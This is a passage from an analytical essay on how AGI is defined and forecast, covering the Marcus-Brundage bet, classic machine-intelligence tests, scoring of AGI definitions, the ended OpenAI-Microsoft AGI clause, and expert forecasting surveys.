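| 3. Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without hallucinations | Ordinary adult | Doubtful, because the best models still state falsehoods |
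| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | Close. Astra solved nearly all of ARC Prize's private games, but these are simpler than most commercial games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Plausible. Software can check that a case exists, but judging persuasiveness takes a lawyer |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Doubtful, because coding agents still fail too often |
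| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Best humans | No convincing example |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Best humans | No convincing example |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Best humans | Disputable. AI has proved famous conjectures, but with human direction |
| 10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Best humans | Close. Astra translated the Navier-Stokes proof in 17 hours |

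Tasks 7, 8 and 9 also require little or no human involvement.

In a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That is defensible if "reliably", "arbitrary" and "almost any" are read literally, since one impressive example can't satisfy any of them. For task 10, Marcus and Brundage later specified a test of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, in which the AI must translate every proof correctly. The proofs may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or can be reached from them with a little extra reading. A system that succeeded with 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

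Six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so Brundage needs at least two of the four hardest. Task 10 is the most likely, probably followed by task 9. For task 9, the judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof can be a "Nobel-caliber" discovery and how much human help is too much. People guided the work on both the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier-Stokes problem, and the Navier-Stokes proof cost more than the bet's suggested limit. The judges could reasonably reject both proofs, but models have another year to produce something that meets the conditions more clearly.

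The odds imply that Brundage was extremely confident, because at ten to one the bet favours him only if his chance of winning is above 91%. Early in 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The Metaculus estimate for AI doing something like task 10 before 2030 was 90%, so forecasters probably thought AI was less likely to do eight of the tasks in time than to do any one of the easier ones.

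Even specific predictions can be hard to judge afterwards. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. On closer inspection, the outcome was more ambiguous than it first appeared, when AI had proved dozens of theorems and the prediction seemed clearly wrong.

A system could do all ten tasks without remembering anything from one week to the next, because each comes with the material it needs. Eight successes would therefore show remarkable breadth but leave the memory requirement in the well-educated-adult definition untested, however generously the tasks were judged. Failing at the hardest tasks is also weak evidence against AGI, since hardly anyone could write a Pulitzer-calibre book.

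### Older tests and GPT-6 Astra

Researchers have proposed tests of machine intelligence for more than 70 years. On September 10, 2026, a week after OpenAI launched Astra, the AGI Society compared the model against many of these tests and said that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, it cited evidence from earlier GPT models, not Astra.

The Lovelace test, from 2001, requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. This was difficult for a program written by hand. Neural networks have made the test easier for a reason unrelated to creativity, because their developers can't trace most of the sentences they produce back to the design. An ordinary poem might therefore pass.

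The coffee test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. Astra can't take it without a robot body. Failure at this test counts against the claim that Astra can do everything people do, but is irrelevant to Google DeepMind's levels, which cover only non-physical tasks.

Nils Nilsson's employment test is more useful because its result is the percentage of human jobs that AI can do. A score of 30% would be informative even if nobody agreed on what score counts as AGI. Running the test properly would mean trying AI in a representative sample of whole jobs, for long enough to include training, meetings and mistakes that surface later. The nearest results, such as Fable 5's on freelance projects, are far narrower, because a project is only part of a freelancer's job.

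The older proposals also include the robot student test, in which a machine enrols at a university and earns a degree as a human student would. Answering every exam question correctly would meet only part of this test, because a student also has to choose courses, work with classmates and build on last year's lectures. Several of the older tests include long-term learning, although they predate the language models that so obviously lack it.

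### Can the definitions settle a claim?

Aguilera Briones approached the problem by scoring definitions of AGI instead of AI systems. His paper, from June 2026, asks whether independent people could use each definition to reach the same verdict about a system. He grouped the definitions by what they count as an achievement and gave each group's main example a low, partial or high score on five criteria:

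- **Test:** Is there a test that a system could clearly pass or fail?
- **Breadth:** Does the definition require ability across very different fields, chosen before anyone sees the results?
- **Autonomy:** Does it state whether the system must act on its own?
- **Comparison:** Does it specify which people, or what other standard, the system must match?
- **Stability:** Will the same rule mean the same thing in later years?

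| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans on a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Well-educated adult | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

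He gave no totals, because a total would hide which part of a definition is weak. He also considered the view that nobody should define AGI. He gave it a low score on the first criterion and couldn't score it on the others.

Aguilera Briones's main example, the claim that AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, mixes two definitions. The comparison with a well-educated adult suggests the strict definition, which covers every broad ability. "Many cognitive tasks" comes from the loosest definition, which lets the person making the claim choose the tasks. A system with no long-term memory meets the loose definition but not the strict one. He concludes that nobody can judge whether the claim is true until its supporters say which tasks count, which people AI is being compared with and who decides.

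His scores are less convincing than this analysis. Chollet's definition scores highly for having a clear test, but the ARC Prize Foundation says that a perfect result on its benchmark would not prove AGI. Failing the benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence against AGI than passing it is for AGI. The well-educated-adult definition also scores highly, although two graders could disagree about whether a model has mastered one of its tasks. Aguilera Briones says that independent raters still need to try the method.

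He also recorded who wrote each definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it and who may change the rules. OpenAI wrote its charter and controls any revision, so it is a poor judge of whether it has met the charter's definition, even if that definition is sound.

### A contract that depended on the answer

OpenAI and Microsoft faced this conflict of interest because money depended on the verdict. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The companies therefore needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived, and the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague for that.

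Accountants could check the profit threshold added in 2023 much more easily, but it measured commercial success rather than general ability. OpenAI might have reached it with a very popular product that did one thing well, or missed it with a general system that lost money.

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the independent expert panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The panel reduced the risk that OpenAI would declare AGI just to escape its obligations, but not the risk that OpenAI would achieve AGI without declaring it, because under the published terms the panel could only review a declaration OpenAI made.

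The panel apparently never had to give a verdict. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition and process were unchanged, but two months later they switched to fixed dates. Revenue-share payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. Willison interprets these changes as the end of the AGI clause.

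OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* refers to the "greater predictability" of the new agreement. The companies haven't explained in detail why they dropped the AGI condition, so the change doesn't prove that the panel couldn't have worked. But a date makes it easier for two companies to plan years of spending, because neither can dispute when it arrives.

### What forecasters mean by AGI

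Public forecasting questions need a rule for deciding the answer, and the rules differ widely. Metaculus's best-known AGI question uses a checklist that includes a long adversarial Turing test, exam questions, programming problems and assembling a complicated model car. A system without a robot body can't satisfy it, however well it reasons. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters instead estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. That rule is simple to check but depends on one person's judgement.

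The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) relies on a vote. Its members include AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11. The respondents included 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered the panel's first survey in 2025.

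The panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It would also have to cost no more than five times as much as human labour to run.

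The median expert thought this was 80% likely. Assuming it does happen, experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

News reports often leave out the assumption that AGI will arrive this century. Including the 20% chance that it won't, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date by which they consider it more likely than not is later than 2050. The standard is also much higher than Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI", which requires only the performance of a median skilled adult. Falling short in a single occupation could keep AI from meeting the experts' standard. Someone could accept the 2050 date and still believe that a weaker form of AGI has already arrived.

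The vote needs careful reading. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises an earlier question, which asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would describe AI progress as "rapid". The published text presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, but someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 30% of the panel to call it rapid.

Small changes in wording can shift experts' forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites a 2023 survey of published AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Yet a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every job made up of those tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view about either date.

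### Most forecasts were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, a good guess would have been six to 18 months.

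He includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054, but OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026.

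The LEAP panel was closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. One early success doesn't show that this estimate was wrong, since 2026 falls within the period. The panel missed more clearly in the 2026 survey, when it predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

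Some optimists were wrong too. Elon Musk guessed in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, describes an offer to bet against this prediction, which an investor proposed raising to $10 million. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted very rapid progress, which has also been slower than expected. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they revised to 75% in July.

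Todd's comparison is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show by how much. Many of the forecasts missed because progress sped up in 2024 and people didn't expect the faster trend to last, so ten such misses are weaker evidence of a general bias than ten unrelated ones. The forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. The panel's definition of AGI concerns performance at work, so these economic forecasts may be as relevant as the ones about FrontierMath.

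*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that the individual forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo have also changed direction, moving their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but dates that move back and forth within two years are a poor basis for decisions that take ten years.

### What if AGI is not a milestone?

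In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden effects. They suggest that if AGI were such a momentous achievement, it should be obvious when someone has built it. They think a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety.

Their argument depends on their view that new technology changes an economy slowly. In a slide presentation, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful, much as testing an engine doesn't show whether anyone will buy the car.

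When the essay appeared in May 2025, at least one announcement would have mattered a great deal, because Microsoft's rights depended on it. But that effect came from the contract rather than from anything the technology did, and the companies have since removed it.

A more serious objection is that some abilities could have sudden effects even if AGI as a whole does not. Todd suggests replacing the term "AGI" with specific stages, such as AI that can automate AI research. In early 2026 he estimated about a 25% chance that this stage would arrive before 2029, and thought it could lead to fully general AI soon afterwards. If he is right, automating AI research may be a threshold that matters, but a system could cross it while still being bad at negotiation or running a shop.

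*Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* raises a different objection, based on an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. A system that could make those decisions well would be very close to AGI by most definitions, and the world would hardly look normal. Narayanan could reply that the change would still be gradual. That would defend his claim about sudden effects, but it would also mean that gradual change can have an extraordinary result.

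If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a company deciding whether to use Astra for refunds should test it on refunds, and can ignore whether OpenAI calls it AGI. Governments would need a separate trigger for safety measures against each danger, such as an AI's ability to attack computer networks. Aguilera Briones adds that these triggers should tolerate some false alarms, because acting too late could be much worse than acting too early. A verdict on AGI should not lean the same way, because a false "yes" is as much a mistake as a false "no".

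Their view does not settle whether AGI has arrived, because someone could agree that no threshold will have sudden effects and still think, as Tyler Cowen did about o3, that AGI is already here.
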